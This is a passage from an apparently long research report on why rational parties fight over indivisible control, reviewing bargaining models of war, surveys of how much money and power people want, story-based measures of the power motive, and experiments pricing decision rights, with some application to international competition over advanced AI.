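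**Turns and lotteries.** The two candidates for the Spanish throne could have taken turns, perhaps three years for the Habsburg and then one for the Hohenzollern. Fearon supposes nobody suggested this because it would have violated so many conventions that neither country could have made it work at home. Mafia bosses, however, apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the idea of a lottery further. If a war would give one side the prize with probability 0.7, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses of war. Both would be better off, even if the prize is indivisible and both love gambling. So two parties who could not bear to share control would still do better to draw lots for it than to fight. But the lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Powell compares it to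 arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing party can't then go to court anyway. In his view, the underlying problem is that nobody can enforce the parties' promises, not that the stakes are indivisible.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon had already described several ways in which rational states might fight because neither could trust the other to keep an agreement. In one of them, a state is growing stronger and its rival knows it. Both would prefer a lasting compromise to war, but the rising state can't commit to not demanding more once it is strong enough to get it. The declining state may therefore attack now to avoid having to accept a worse peace later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

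Powell showed that a declining state prefers to fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. This assumes that both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, for example, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A slow decline is less dangerous, because each year's loss is too small to justify a war.

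The problem is worst when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. If two sides can divide such territory finely enough, they can keep adjusting the balance between them. Fearon says that war becomes possible only when even the smallest feasible concession causes a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning a war. Control of a single decisive technology could easily cause such a jump.

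This weakens each of the compromises. A party that takes the first turn in charge can use it to cancel the other party's turn, and one that sells its share of control cannot stop the buyer from taking the money back. The model's guaranteed material share has the same weakness, because nobody can enforce it against a winner who controls everything.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to countries competing to build artificial superintelligence. Its writer guesses that if only one country built it, that country would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all the others, which could then no longer hold it to any treaty it had signed. The other countries would much rather share in its wealth than risk a nuclear war, but since they couldn't rely on its promise to share, they might attack before it succeeded. The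 writer suggests looking for ways to make these promises credible, such as better lie detection or AI systems that refuse to help one country disempower the rest. Any agreement to divide control of the technology would also need a way to make promises credible.

Even two parties with k = 0 could fight over control of a technology, because whoever controls it decides who gets the money. They would stop if someone could guarantee their shares of the money. Two parties with a high k could also reach a settlement, but they would have to share control, because money would not satisfy either of them. Their settlement would depend on the hardest kind of promise to enforce, since each concession of control makes it easier for the other side to demand more.

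In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler, hoping to find out how much would satisfy him. Powell argues that uncertainty about Hitler's aims can explain the concessions but not the war, which came as Britain grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. A few days before the war began, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Chamberlain that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

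## Surveys of how much money and power people want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 42 samples from 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. The two psychologists suspected that people would name smaller sums if they thought about the long hours, risky investments or crimes it might take to get them. So, as they explained in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022), they presented the money as a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The eight prizes rose by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

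In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. But in every country a minority chose the top prize of $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that 32% of Americans but only 8% of Chinese participants chose the top prize in the first round of the study, and that the share in the second round ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. The most common choices were between $1 million and $10 million. Very few people chose $1 billion, but more chose $100 billion.

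The jump at the top prize suggests that most people have a rough figure in mind, while a minority take the most they can get and might have taken a trillion dollars if the researchers had offered it. If the wish for money only faded as the sums grew, the top prize should have been the least popular of the large ones. But $100 billion was also the only prize that made the winner richer than everyone else, so some people may have chosen it to come first rather than to have the money, a motive Keynes would have called a relative need.

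Most people refused the $100 billion, even though the prizes were free and someone content with $10 million had no reason to turn down more. This supports the abundance argument, because a person who owns $100,000 today would own $100 million after Drexler's thousandfold expansion, ten times what most people in most of these countries asked for.

The minority who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence more than other people did. They were also more common in countries where people accept large differences in power. Reynolds reports that gender, class, education and political ideology made no difference. Those who chose the top prize mentioned solving social problems more often than others did, but most still planned to spend the money on themselves, and they cared no more than anyone else about other people's welfare.

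Some people may want enormous wealth because it gives them control over others, which would explain the link with valuing power. But psychologists who study values usually count wealth as a form of power, so people who care about money are likely to score higher on "power" for that reason alone.

Most of the participants had presumably never had $10 million, and they might want more once they did, as Aristotle said of people who had once been content with two obols. The economist Richard Easterlin found support for this in American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which listed ten goods, such as a holiday home and a second car, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people want about two more goods than they have, however much they earn. Bain objects in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin used only selected parts of the data and sometimes used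 education as a stand-in for income. Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed everyone's answers and found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and many had none.

Bain is arguing for a position, and at least one economics journal has rejected the reanalysis. A list of ten goods also can't show whether people want other goods, though this is equally a problem for Easterlin. The lottery study gives a better reason to doubt Easterlin. If wants kept pace with income, people in rich countries should have asked for more than people in poor ones, but a country's level of development made no difference.

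### Happiness can keep rising after wanting stops

Research on income and happiness seems to contradict the lottery study. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happy, worried or sad the day before. In 2021, the happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

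Killingsworth and Kahneman then looked for an explanation together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three concluded that the plateau exists only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all after that. For people in the middle, happiness rose steadily with income, and for the happiest it rose even faster above $100,000. They think the earlier study missed this because most well-off people gave the happiest possible answers to its yes-or-no questions, so the answers showed who was unhappy but not how happy everyone else was.

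Even the remaining plateau may not be real. Arslan (*The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, 2024) points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When he reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve. If happiness levelled off at all among the unhappiest people, it did so above $200,000, where there were few people to study.

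Killingsworth's later *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups of 2,129 and 49 people. The smaller group came from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, and each member was worth more than $125 million, according to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups close to 6. The results give no sign of a point at which money stops mattering. However, the study compared different people in different decades, and Killingsworth published it himself without peer review, according to Xataka On's *To No One’s Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does*.

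The differences in everyday happiness are small, however. In the phone study, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. If the same logarithmic pattern continued indefinitely, a thousandfold rise in income would add about 12 points, and having 90% of a fixed total instead of half would add about one. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues or how much of it money causes, but on these figures the extra share in Drexler's argument would hardly be worth a fight to someone who cared only about feeling good.

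People care about more than feeling good, so their desire for money can level off at a different point from their happiness. A retired teacher with $10 million might be slightly happier with $100 million and still not want it, because she has enough for everything she plans to do. A financier might get no happier after his first $10 million and still work eighty hours a week for more. Happiness studies compare how people feel at the incomes they have, whereas the lottery study asked people what they would choose. If both are right, most people stop wanting more money before it stops being associated with greater happiness.

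Wanting matters more than happiness for the question of conflict, since people fight for what they want whether or not it makes them happy. Similarly, someone like Baron Holstein may pursue power without getting much pleasure from it.

### Power comes last among people's values

The lottery offered only money, not power. The best-known evidence on how much people say they care about power comes from a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi sorted the values into ten types and averaged the ratings separately for roughly representative samples of adults, for schoolteachers, and for college students. The table shows four of the ten types.

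| Type of value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (such as being helpful, honest and loyal) | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction (such as freedom and choosing one's own goals) | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Achievement (such as success and ambition) | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Power (social power, authority, wealth and public image) | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

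Power ranked last of the ten values in all three sets. American students rated it higher than students elsewhere did, but still ranked it last. Self-direction, which is close to what this report calls autonomy, came second or tied for second. Samples from black African countries and Fiji were an exception, rating self-direction much lower and putting conformity first. Overall, people say they value control over their own lives much more than control over other people.

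But only two of the four items in the power score, social power and authority, concern command over others. A miser who avoids company, or someone who just worries about his reputation, could also score fairly high. Schwartz later separated dominance over people from control of resources, but the 2001 averages combine them.

People may also give the answers they think they should. Schwartz and Bardi rejected this possibility for two reasons. People's ratings of values are related to what they do, including how they vote and what jobs they choose. And in Finland and Israel, people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light did not rate values differently from other people.

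These checks show that the survey can tell people apart, but not that its average for power is accurate. If everyone understated their interest in power by the same amount, the ranking of individuals would stay the same and the average would be too low. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation makes this more plausible. They argue that the pursuit of power often harms or exploits others and damages the relationships that groups depend on, so parents and other authorities have a reason to discourage it. Children would then learn to disapprove of wanting power, and could also learn to hide that they want it. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, a study of children in the first years of school, found that power and achievement together were already the least important group of values, and that their importance fell further across four measurements. The children may have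 come to want these things less, or they may have learned to say so.

### Richer countries and richer people

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that when people become prosperous enough to take survival for granted, they give more weight to freedom and self-expression. Welzel tested this on 49 nations in the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national polls. According to *Cultures and Persons*, he found that growing wealth predicted a rise in "emancipative" values, which stress freedom of choice and equality, and that these values also predicted growing wealth. For nations that joined the survey late, he estimated earlier values by projecting later trends backwards. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes a rival theory, in which values had to change before economies could grow.

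If Inglehart and Welzel are right, abundance should make people less willing to let others rule them, but this doesn't tell us whether it weakens their own wish to rule. Schwartz's survey is more relevant. *Value consensus and importance a cross-national study* (Schwartz and Sagie, 2000) compared 7,856 teachers in 42 nations and found that those in more developed countries gave less importance to "self-enhancement", which combines power with achievement. This is some evidence against the claim that wealth leaves the desire for power unchanged. But the teachers in rich countries may have cared less about achievement and just as much about power, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including inequality. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* found that a ranking of values running from dominance to amenability was more typical of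 countries that were both poorer and more unequal, so either poverty or inequality could be the cause.

Within countries, better-off people seem to want more. Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020), in *The more you have, the more you want?*, found in two cross-national studies that people of higher social class had a stronger desire for wealth and status. This could mean that people who want wealth are more likely to get it, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they changed how high people believed their own class to be. Those in the upper-class group expressed a stronger desire. In *More you have more you want*, a summary for the psychologists' society SPSP, they suggest that the rich want more because they define themselves by what they have.

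Bain and Bongiorno, however, found that class made no difference to who chose the $100 billion. Both results can be true, because wanting something strongly is different from wanting an unlimited amount. A surgeon may care more than a cleaner about getting richer, and both may think $10 million would be enough. The experiments also changed only how people saw themselves, and presumably only briefly, whereas people who actually become rich have years to get used to it.

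Wang and colleagues' findings bear only indirectly on struggles for control, because neither wealth nor status is power over others. They are more of a problem for Drexler's hope that abundance will ease competition for status, because the rich society he imagines would still be very unequal. In *Economic inequality affects wealth desire*, a summary of their later research, Wang, Jetten and Steffens report that higher inequality makes everyone, not just the rich, want wealth and status more.

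People who already have some power over others seem to value it more. Cisłak, Wójcik and Białobrzeska (2022), in *Social Position and Personal Versus Social Focus*, used a 2012 survey of 48,105 people in 29 countries, mostly European, and found that managers cared more than other people about self-enhancement (power and success). They think managers' higher sense of their own social rank explains part of the difference. But it could equally be that people who care about these things apply for management jobs, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. Both imply that the population average understates how much people in charge want power.

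### Strength of desire and the people who compete

None of these surveys measures anything like k, the strength of a party's taste for control in the bargaining model. A person who rates power at 2 out of 7 has not said whether she would give up a tenth of her salary to be in charge. Picking $100 billion in an imaginary lottery requires no sacrifice, and neither does sounding modest. Some researchers therefore make people pay real money for power, and others score the power motive from stories people write, partly because these scores have little connection with what people say about themselves.

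The other difficulty is that the people who end up in charge are not a random sample of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people badly want power over others and that they are ten times as likely as others to compete for high office. They would make up about 34% of the competitors. If two people chosen at random from the population controlled the two parties with the powerful technology, the chance that at least one of them badly wanted power would be about 10%. If the two were chosen at random from the competitors, the chance would be about 57%, even though an accurate survey of the whole population would find that only 5% badly wanted power.

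## Scoring the power motive from stories and speeches

Since the 1950s, some psychologists have tried to measure the power motive without asking people about it. They show people pictures, ask them to write stories, and count how often the characters try to affect each other. This count is their score for n Power ("need for power").

People with high scores enjoy having an impact on others and, according to Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) in *Implicit motives*, dislike it when others have an impact on them. The impact can be physical, mental or emotional, so it is broader than power over others. For example, a comedian can have an impact on a stranger by making her laugh, without deciding anything for her.

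### From pictures to a score

The procedure is called the Picture Story Exercise.

1. People write short stories about four to eight pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger or two women working in a laboratory.
2. Coders train on practice stories until they agree with an expert more than 85% of the time.
3. They then mark power images, using rules by the psychologist David Winter. A character may act forcefully, try to control or persuade someone, give help or advice that nobody asked for, try to impress people, arouse strong emotions in someone, or worry about reputation.
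4. They count the images and correct for length, for example by working out the number per thousand words.

Suppose someone writes: "The captain refuses to let the passenger back on board until she apologises in front of the crew. It is raining, and both of them would like some tea." Only the first sentence contains a power image, because the captain is controlling what the passenger does. One image in 29 words is about 34 per thousand, though a real score would combine several longer stories. If the captain had instead lent the passenger a coat she hadn't asked for, the first sentence would still have scored, because unsolicited help also counts. The total alone therefore doesn't distinguish coercion from unsolicited help.

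In experiments, researchers compared stories by people whose power motive they expected to be active with stories by other people, and based these rules on the kinds of image that were more common in the first group. *A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation Arousal, Reward and Frustration* (Schultheiss, 2007) describes the main comparisons, which included candidates in student elections with students who weren't running, and students who acted as experimenters with students who were participants. In a later test, people who had watched *The Godfather Part II* wrote more power imagery than people who had watched a neutral documentary.

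### Whether the score measures a lasting motive

If n Power is a lasting disposition, people should get similar scores each time they take the test. Schultheiss and Köllner give typical correlations between two tests of implicit motives as 0.71 after a day, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. At 0.37, about 62% of the people in the top half would still be there a year later, compared with 50% by chance. Schultheiss cites higher correlations for n Power specifically, including 0.55 after eight months. Even so, one set of stories doesn't reliably show what a particular person wants.

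Scores are also inconsistent within a single test, since someone who writes about power for one picture may not for the next. Defenders reply that people want impact in some situations and not in others. A manager might want to dominate meetings but not his family. People's pattern of responses to particular pictures was moderately stable over two weeks in one study and over 18 months in another.

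Scores from the stories people write are almost unrelated to scores from questionnaires in which they describe themselves. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues, 2010) puts the average overlap at less than 1% of the variance, but the review it cites covered only the achievement motive, the wish to do things well. A later review that included power found a correlation of 0.04, an overlap of less than 0.2%. The two kinds of score still did not agree when researchers asked people about the same pictures, using questions that matched the coding rules.

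People's story scores may differ from their own ratings of how much they want power because they don't know how much they want it. But the two would also differ if one measure was invalid, so the story score has to predict something else, such as how people behave. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss, 2008) describes an experiment in which people argued on video about the ethics of animal experiments. Judges found people with high n Power, the need for power scored from stories, more persuasive and competent, but not more assertive or less friendly. The high scorers spoke more fluently and gestured more, and these differences explained why they seemed competent better than the content of their arguments did.

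High scorers are also more likely to reach the top levels of management in hierarchical companies. This is better evidence than the link with student elections, because researchers built the scoring rules partly by looking for what distinguished the student candidates.

### Winning and losing in the laboratory

The most direct evidence that some people enjoy power for its own sake comes from rigged contests, in which two people of the same sex competed on a computer task and the experimenters decided who would win. Schultheiss reports that in three studies of young men, testosterone tended to rise after a victory and fall after a defeat in those with higher n Power. In women, n Power predicted a rise in testosterone whether they won or lost.

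The task also contained a hidden sequence of movements, which participants learned without noticing. Men and women with high n Power learned it better if they had won and worse if they had lost. Low scorers did the opposite, as if beating someone had been unpleasant. Self-reported dominance did not predict these results. Winning therefore seems to reward some people even when little is at stake, though beating a stranger on a computer task isn't much like deciding what happens to forty employees.

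The hormonal findings have not held up well. Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues, including Schultheiss, ran a similar contest with 326 people in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* (2017). In men with higher n Power, testosterone tended to rise after losing and fall after winning, the reverse of the earlier result. Women not on the pill showed the pattern that earlier studies had found in men.

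Oxford and colleagues also let participants choose how loud a blast of noise their opponents would hear after losing a round. They had predicted that people with high n Power would become more aggressive during the contest, but found no direct link. The learning results are therefore better evidence for an intrinsic reward than the hormone results are, and neither supports the simple view that power-hungry people are aggressive.

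### McClelland's two forms of the power motive

The psychologist David McClelland thought the power motive took two forms. People with a personalized power motive want to dominate for their own sake, while people with a socialized one want to use their influence on behalf of a group or institution.

McClelland distinguished two forms of the power motive by looking for signs of self-restraint in the stories, which researchers usually measure by counting negations such as "not". *Power Is the Great Motivator* (McClelland and Burnham, 1976) reports that people whose stories contained many power images and little restraint were more often rude, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually, and collected fancy cars and big offices. Those whose stories combined power imagery with restraint were elected to office more often, controlled their drinking and wanted to serve others.

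McClelland and the consultant David Burnham then studied more than 50 managers in one large American company. They judged managers by the morale of the people under them. To check that morale mattered, they surveyed at least three employees in each of the company's 16 sales districts in April 1973. Districts with higher morale had larger gains in sales that year.

More than 70% of the managers scored above the average person on n Power, and the better managers tended to score higher still. Better and poorer managers differed most clearly in whether their need for power exceeded their need to be liked, which was true of 80% of the better sales managers and 10% of the poorer ones. In research, product development and operations, the figures were 73% and 22%. McClelland and Burnham thought managers who need to be liked make too many exceptions to the rules, which seems unfair to everyone else.

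The best managers had high n Power, a low need to be liked, and strong restraint. They tended to lead democratically or by coaching. Managers who wanted personal power could inspire loyalty, but their departments often fell into disorder when they left, because employees had been loyal to the manager rather than to the company.

These numbers come from a single company, and only some of its 50-odd managers were in sales, so the 80% and 10% figures may represent very few people. Schultheiss and Köllner also cite recent research in which a need for friendly relationships made managers more effective, perhaps because workplaces have changed.

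The distinction helps explain how people use power, but those with a socialized power motive may still be unwilling to give power up. McClelland and Burnham found that the restrained, public-spirited managers believed strongly in centralised authority. Two such people could fight bitterly over who controls a powerful technology, even if both sincerely wanted to use it for everyone's benefit. Money might be even less likely to settle the dispute than if they wanted power for themselves, because each would feel that accepting a payment let everyone else down.

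### Presidents and the approach of war

Heads of state rarely agree to write stories for researchers, so Winter adapted his scoring rules for speeches, letters and other documents. An early study by Donley and Winter, which Time reported, covered the inaugural addresses of twelve presidents from Theodore Roosevelt to Nixon. Theodore Roosevelt and Kennedy scored highest, each with 8.3 power images per thousand words, followed by Truman with 7.3 and Lyndon Johnson with 6.8.

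Winter later scored the inaugural addresses of every president since Washington. According to Schultheiss, presidents who used more power imagery were more likely to wage war, to be assassinated, and to be considered great by historians. The finding on assassination depends on only four deaths. A single address also gives little text to score. At 8.3 images per thousand words, a 1,400-word speech contains about twelve images, and two fewer would put the president's score below Truman's.

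To study war, Winter compared documents from crises that led to fighting with documents from similar crises that did not. The slides *War Motives* give results for nine such pairs. The score in the table is power imagery minus affiliation imagery (references to friendly relations). A positive difference means the crisis that led to fighting had the higher score, as Winter's theory predicts.

| Crisis that led to fighting | Crisis settled peacefully | Difference in score | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
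|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican War | Oregon boundary dispute | +0.92 | Yes |
| American Civil War | Compromise of 1850 | +0.05 | No |
| First World War | Crises of 1909–1912 | +0.97 | Yes |
| Poland, 1939 | Munich, 1938 | +0.46 | Yes |
| US and Japan, 1941 | US and Japan, 1939 | −1.16 | No |
| US in Vietnam | US in Indochina | +0.48 | No |
| Soviet Union in Hungary | Soviet Union in Poland | +2.21 | Yes |
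| Bay of Pigs | Cuban Missile Crisis | +0.62 | No |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | +0.05 | No |

Eight of the nine differences are in the predicted direction. If imagery were unrelated to war, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time, assuming nobody chose the pairs with the result in mind.

The same slides give the combined score early and late in two crises. In British and German government messages of July 1914, it rose from −8.3 to 3.3. In American and Soviet messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis, it fell from 10.7 to −10.5. The early messages had a more threatening tone in the Cuban crisis than in 1914, so a forecast based on them alone would have been wrong.

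### Objections to scoring leaders from their speeches

In *Inference*'s "Prophesying War", Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone criticise Winter's book on war, which uses eight pairs of crises. They object that he chose his cases by their outcomes, and that most of the "peaceful" crises were early stages of the same conflict. War followed Munich within a year, for example. If tension builds for years before a war, the later crisis in a pair will naturally contain more talk of force.

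Winter replied in Inference that the close matching was deliberate, because it keeps other things as similar as possible. He also pointed out that the Mexican and Oregon disputes were separate, simultaneous conflicts, as were the Soviet disputes with Hungary and Poland. His reply holds up well for those two pairs, both of which gave clear results. The same government handled both crises in each pair, so neither a new leader nor the general mood of the period can explain the difference. The reply doesn't help with Munich, where Hitler's aims need not have changed in a year.

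Quinn and Stone also criticise how Winter chose and scored texts. In 1861, a northern newspaper's transcript of a speech by Lincoln had one power image in 243 words, or about 4 per thousand. A shorter report in a South Carolina newspaper had two, or about 17 per thousand, and Winter concluded that the southern paper had made Lincoln sound much more threatening. Quinn and Stone reply that a summary is bound to contain more power images per word than the full speech. They also object that coders counted Lincoln's reference to the "protection" of industry by tariffs. Winter answered that coders count themes instead of words, and that trained coders easily reach 90% agreement. But high agreement doesn't show that coders are counting the right thing, and one extra image in so short a text changes the rate a lot.

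Presidents seldom write their speeches alone, so a high score might reflect a speechwriter's motives rather than the president's. One could reply that a president chooses his speechwriters and decides what to say. *War Motives* counts images separately in successive drafts of Kennedy's letters and his speech during the missile crisis. Comparing the drafts can show how much editing changes the score, but not whether Kennedy or an adviser made the changes. Who wrote the words matters a great deal for finding out whether Kennedy enjoyed power, though it may not matter for predicting war.

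The small number of cases is now less of a problem, because *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026) combined 24 studies that compared documents from more and less intense conflicts. Documents from the more intense conflicts scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on power imagery. If scores follow a bell curve, a document from a more intense conflict would have more power imagery than one from a milder conflict about 65% of the time. The evidence that affiliation imagery prevents escalation was much weaker.

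None of this proves that leaders go to war because they love power, since a frightened leader, or one who has already decided to fight for other reasons, will also talk about force. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German reports in 1914 exaggerated the power imagery in the other side's statements and toned down their own side's. This pattern resembles the mutual fear Hobbes described.

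Votes in the US Senate are more informative, because everyone in a debate is reacting to the same events. In seven debates over war or war policy, from the War of 1812 to the invasion of Iraq, senators who voted for war used more power imagery than those who voted against it, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. Some of the difference is presumably because arguing for a war involves talking about force.

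### Coding by language models

Hand coding is slow, which is one reason many studies are small. An earlier shortcut estimated motive scores from word counts. HuMAN-Lab's *Content-coding motive measures can be approcimated with automated word counts* describes this as an approximation. Winter wrote in his reply to Quinn and Stone that nobody had yet programmed computers to count themes nearly as reliably as trained people.

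Language models can now do this coding. In *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans’*, Nilsson, Runge and colleagues trained models on stories that experts had already coded. The models scored 0.92 for power on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, according to the supplementary material. Single human coders averaged 0.75 in four earlier papers, ranging from 0.65 to 0.81, though the comparison isn't exact because they coded different stories. Some projects that averaged several coders' scores reached 0.83 to 0.89.

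Other researchers have built similar tools. In *Motivational Computing*, Ring (2026) describes a model trained on more than 350,000 coded sentences. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* reports accuracy comparable to that of experts on both original and translated stories.

These models remove most of the disagreement between coders, but that was never the method's most serious weakness. A person may still write a different kind of story a year later, and because the models are trained on human coding, they reproduce any mistake in Winter's rules. They do make it practical to score thousands of people repeatedly, which a proper test of satiation would need.

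### Whether success satisfies the motive

Two psychologists in this tradition, John Atkinson and David Birch, proposed a theory of satiation, in which a motive fades once a person has acted on it, until something arouses it again. Schultheiss and Köllner mention the theory as one explanation of why people don't write about power for every picture, but say that tests of it have had inconsistent results.

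If the theory is right, the desire for power works like hunger. Dinner satisfies us only until the next day, but we don't need a bigger one every night. The owner of the engineering firm might satisfy her power motive every weekday by making decisions about forty people and never want to make decisions about four hundred. Her desire would last all her life without growing, whereas Russell expected people who get power to want more of it. She would still refuse to sell the firm and fight anyone who wanted her job.

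The laboratory contests give only hints about whether winning or losing strengthens the power motive. High scorers who won learned the winning movements better, so success encouraged them to repeat what had worked, but this doesn't mean they wanted power more afterwards. Schultheiss reports that women who lost used more power imagery when writing about a picture of a woman baring her teeth, though not about pictures of judges or basketball players. He interprets this as a need to assert themselves. If so, losing may strengthen the motive, at least for a few minutes.

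Evidence from careers is even thinner. University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007) describes Winter's scoring of speeches by Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, who ran against each other for president in 1996. Power imagery had increased in Clinton's speeches and decreased in Dole's. Clinton's increase fits Russell's view, since he had been president for almost four years. But Dole had led his party in the Senate for years, so on Russell's view his score should have gone up too. McClelland and Burnham's managers had high scores, but they may have had them before they became managers. To test whether success changes the motive, researchers would need to score the same people before and after promotion and compare them with people who were passed over.

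The relation between n Power and money is just as uncertain. None of the findings above compares the scores of rich and poor people, or of the same people before and after they became rich, so they can't show whether wealth strengthens the power motive, weakens it or doesn't affect it. Schultheiss mentions that high scorers are more likely to buy extravagant cars and other showy goods, which somewhat supports Keynes's hope that money can serve as an outlet for ambition. He also says that they are drawn to jobs in which they can teach. A rich society could afford many more teachers, and one teacher's influence on her pupils doesn't reduce the influence of a teacher in the next town. Some people with a strong power motive might therefore be content without competing for the most powerful position.

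The n Power score also cannot stand in for k, the taste for control in the bargaining model. Schultheiss and Köllner conclude that story scores mostly predict spontaneous behaviour, while self-reports better predict deliberate choices. In one experiment, the achievement motive in people's stories predicted how well they did at arithmetic but not whether they volunteered to lead a group, while their questionnaire answers predicted volunteering but not arithmetic performance. If the power motive works the same way, a high score may predict that a manager will talk fluently and gesture in a meeting, but not what she would give up to run it.

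## Experiments that put a price on power over others

A manager who takes a pay cut to run her own department may value power for its own sake, or only for what it brings her, such as the chance to hire better people. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to remove those benefits and see whether she still takes the pay cut.

Adam Smith expected that some people would pay for power over others. In his Glasgow lectures of 1762–63, he said that a democracy of slave owners would never abolish slavery, because the owners loved domination and preferred giving orders to bargaining with people they thought beneath them. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) quotes him and measures how much people will give up to keep control of a decision.

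### Keeping a decision or handing it over

In their experiment, students in Zurich played ten games, each as either a "principal" or an "agent". The principal starts with the right to run a project that affects both players' earnings, and can hand this right to the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions of it and chooses its chance of success, with a higher chance costing more.

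In one game, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if she runs it her way and 190 if the agent runs it his way. A failed project pays her 100. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should choose a 60% chance of success, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with an average of 136. When the agent is in charge, he bears the cost, so she would also average 136 points if he chose a 40% chance of success.

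Each principal stated the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent take over. On these numbers, a principal who doesn't mind who decides should say 40%. One who says 65% is refusing offers worth up to about 158 points on average to keep a project worth 136.

She might have other reasons for saying 65%, such as a dislike of risk or a concern for what the agent earns. So in the second part of the experiment, the researchers turned her answers into pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair gave her and another participant the payoffs they would have had if she had kept the project, and the other gave them the payoffs from delegating it on her minimum terms. She then said how much guaranteed money she would accept in place of each lottery. The researchers didn't tell her where the lotteries came from, and neither participant had any control over the outcome.

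Her answer in the first part implied that she liked the two arrangements equally. If she now valued the delegation lottery more, the difference must have been the value she placed on making the decision herself. On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more, and most of them placed a positive value on deciding.

In half of the games the researchers doubled every payoff, and the players gave up correspondingly more to be the one deciding. This matters for the abundance argument, because if deciding were worth a fixed sum, such as $5, nobody would risk a fortune for it. But doubling the stakes of a game doesn't make the players rich, and they may have thought of the payoffs in both versions as pocket money.

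More surprisingly, principals valued the right to decide more when their interests were closer to the agent's. If they had mainly wanted to gain an advantage over the agent, we would expect the opposite.

In this design, whoever runs the project determines the principal's earnings as well as the agent's. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) point out in *Preferences for Power* that Bartling and colleagues therefore accept that they cannot tell whether people wanted to affect someone else's earnings or to stop someone else from affecting theirs.

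### The Power Game

Pikulina and Tergiman therefore designed a game in which a player's decision about her partner does not affect her own earnings, apart from the price she pays to make it. They ran it with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University.

1. A player and an anonymous partner will receive $12.30 each if she does nothing.
2. She can pay to set her partner's earnings at any amount from $0 to $16.30. The price changes from round to round and never exceeds $2. In one round, the experimenters pay her 25 cents to do it.
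3. Later, she chooses between two fixed outcomes, which are the one she paid for and $12.30 each.

Suppose a player pays $1 and gives her partner nothing, so that she ends up with $11.30 and her partner with $0. Later she chooses between this same outcome and $12.30 each. If she picks the same outcome again, she wanted her partner to have nothing and was willing to lose a dollar for it. If she picks $12.30 each, leaving her partner with nothing wasn't worth a dollar to her, and she paid the first time for the chance to decide what her partner earned.

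When players had paid a price above zero, they later abandoned the outcome they had paid for 55% of the time.

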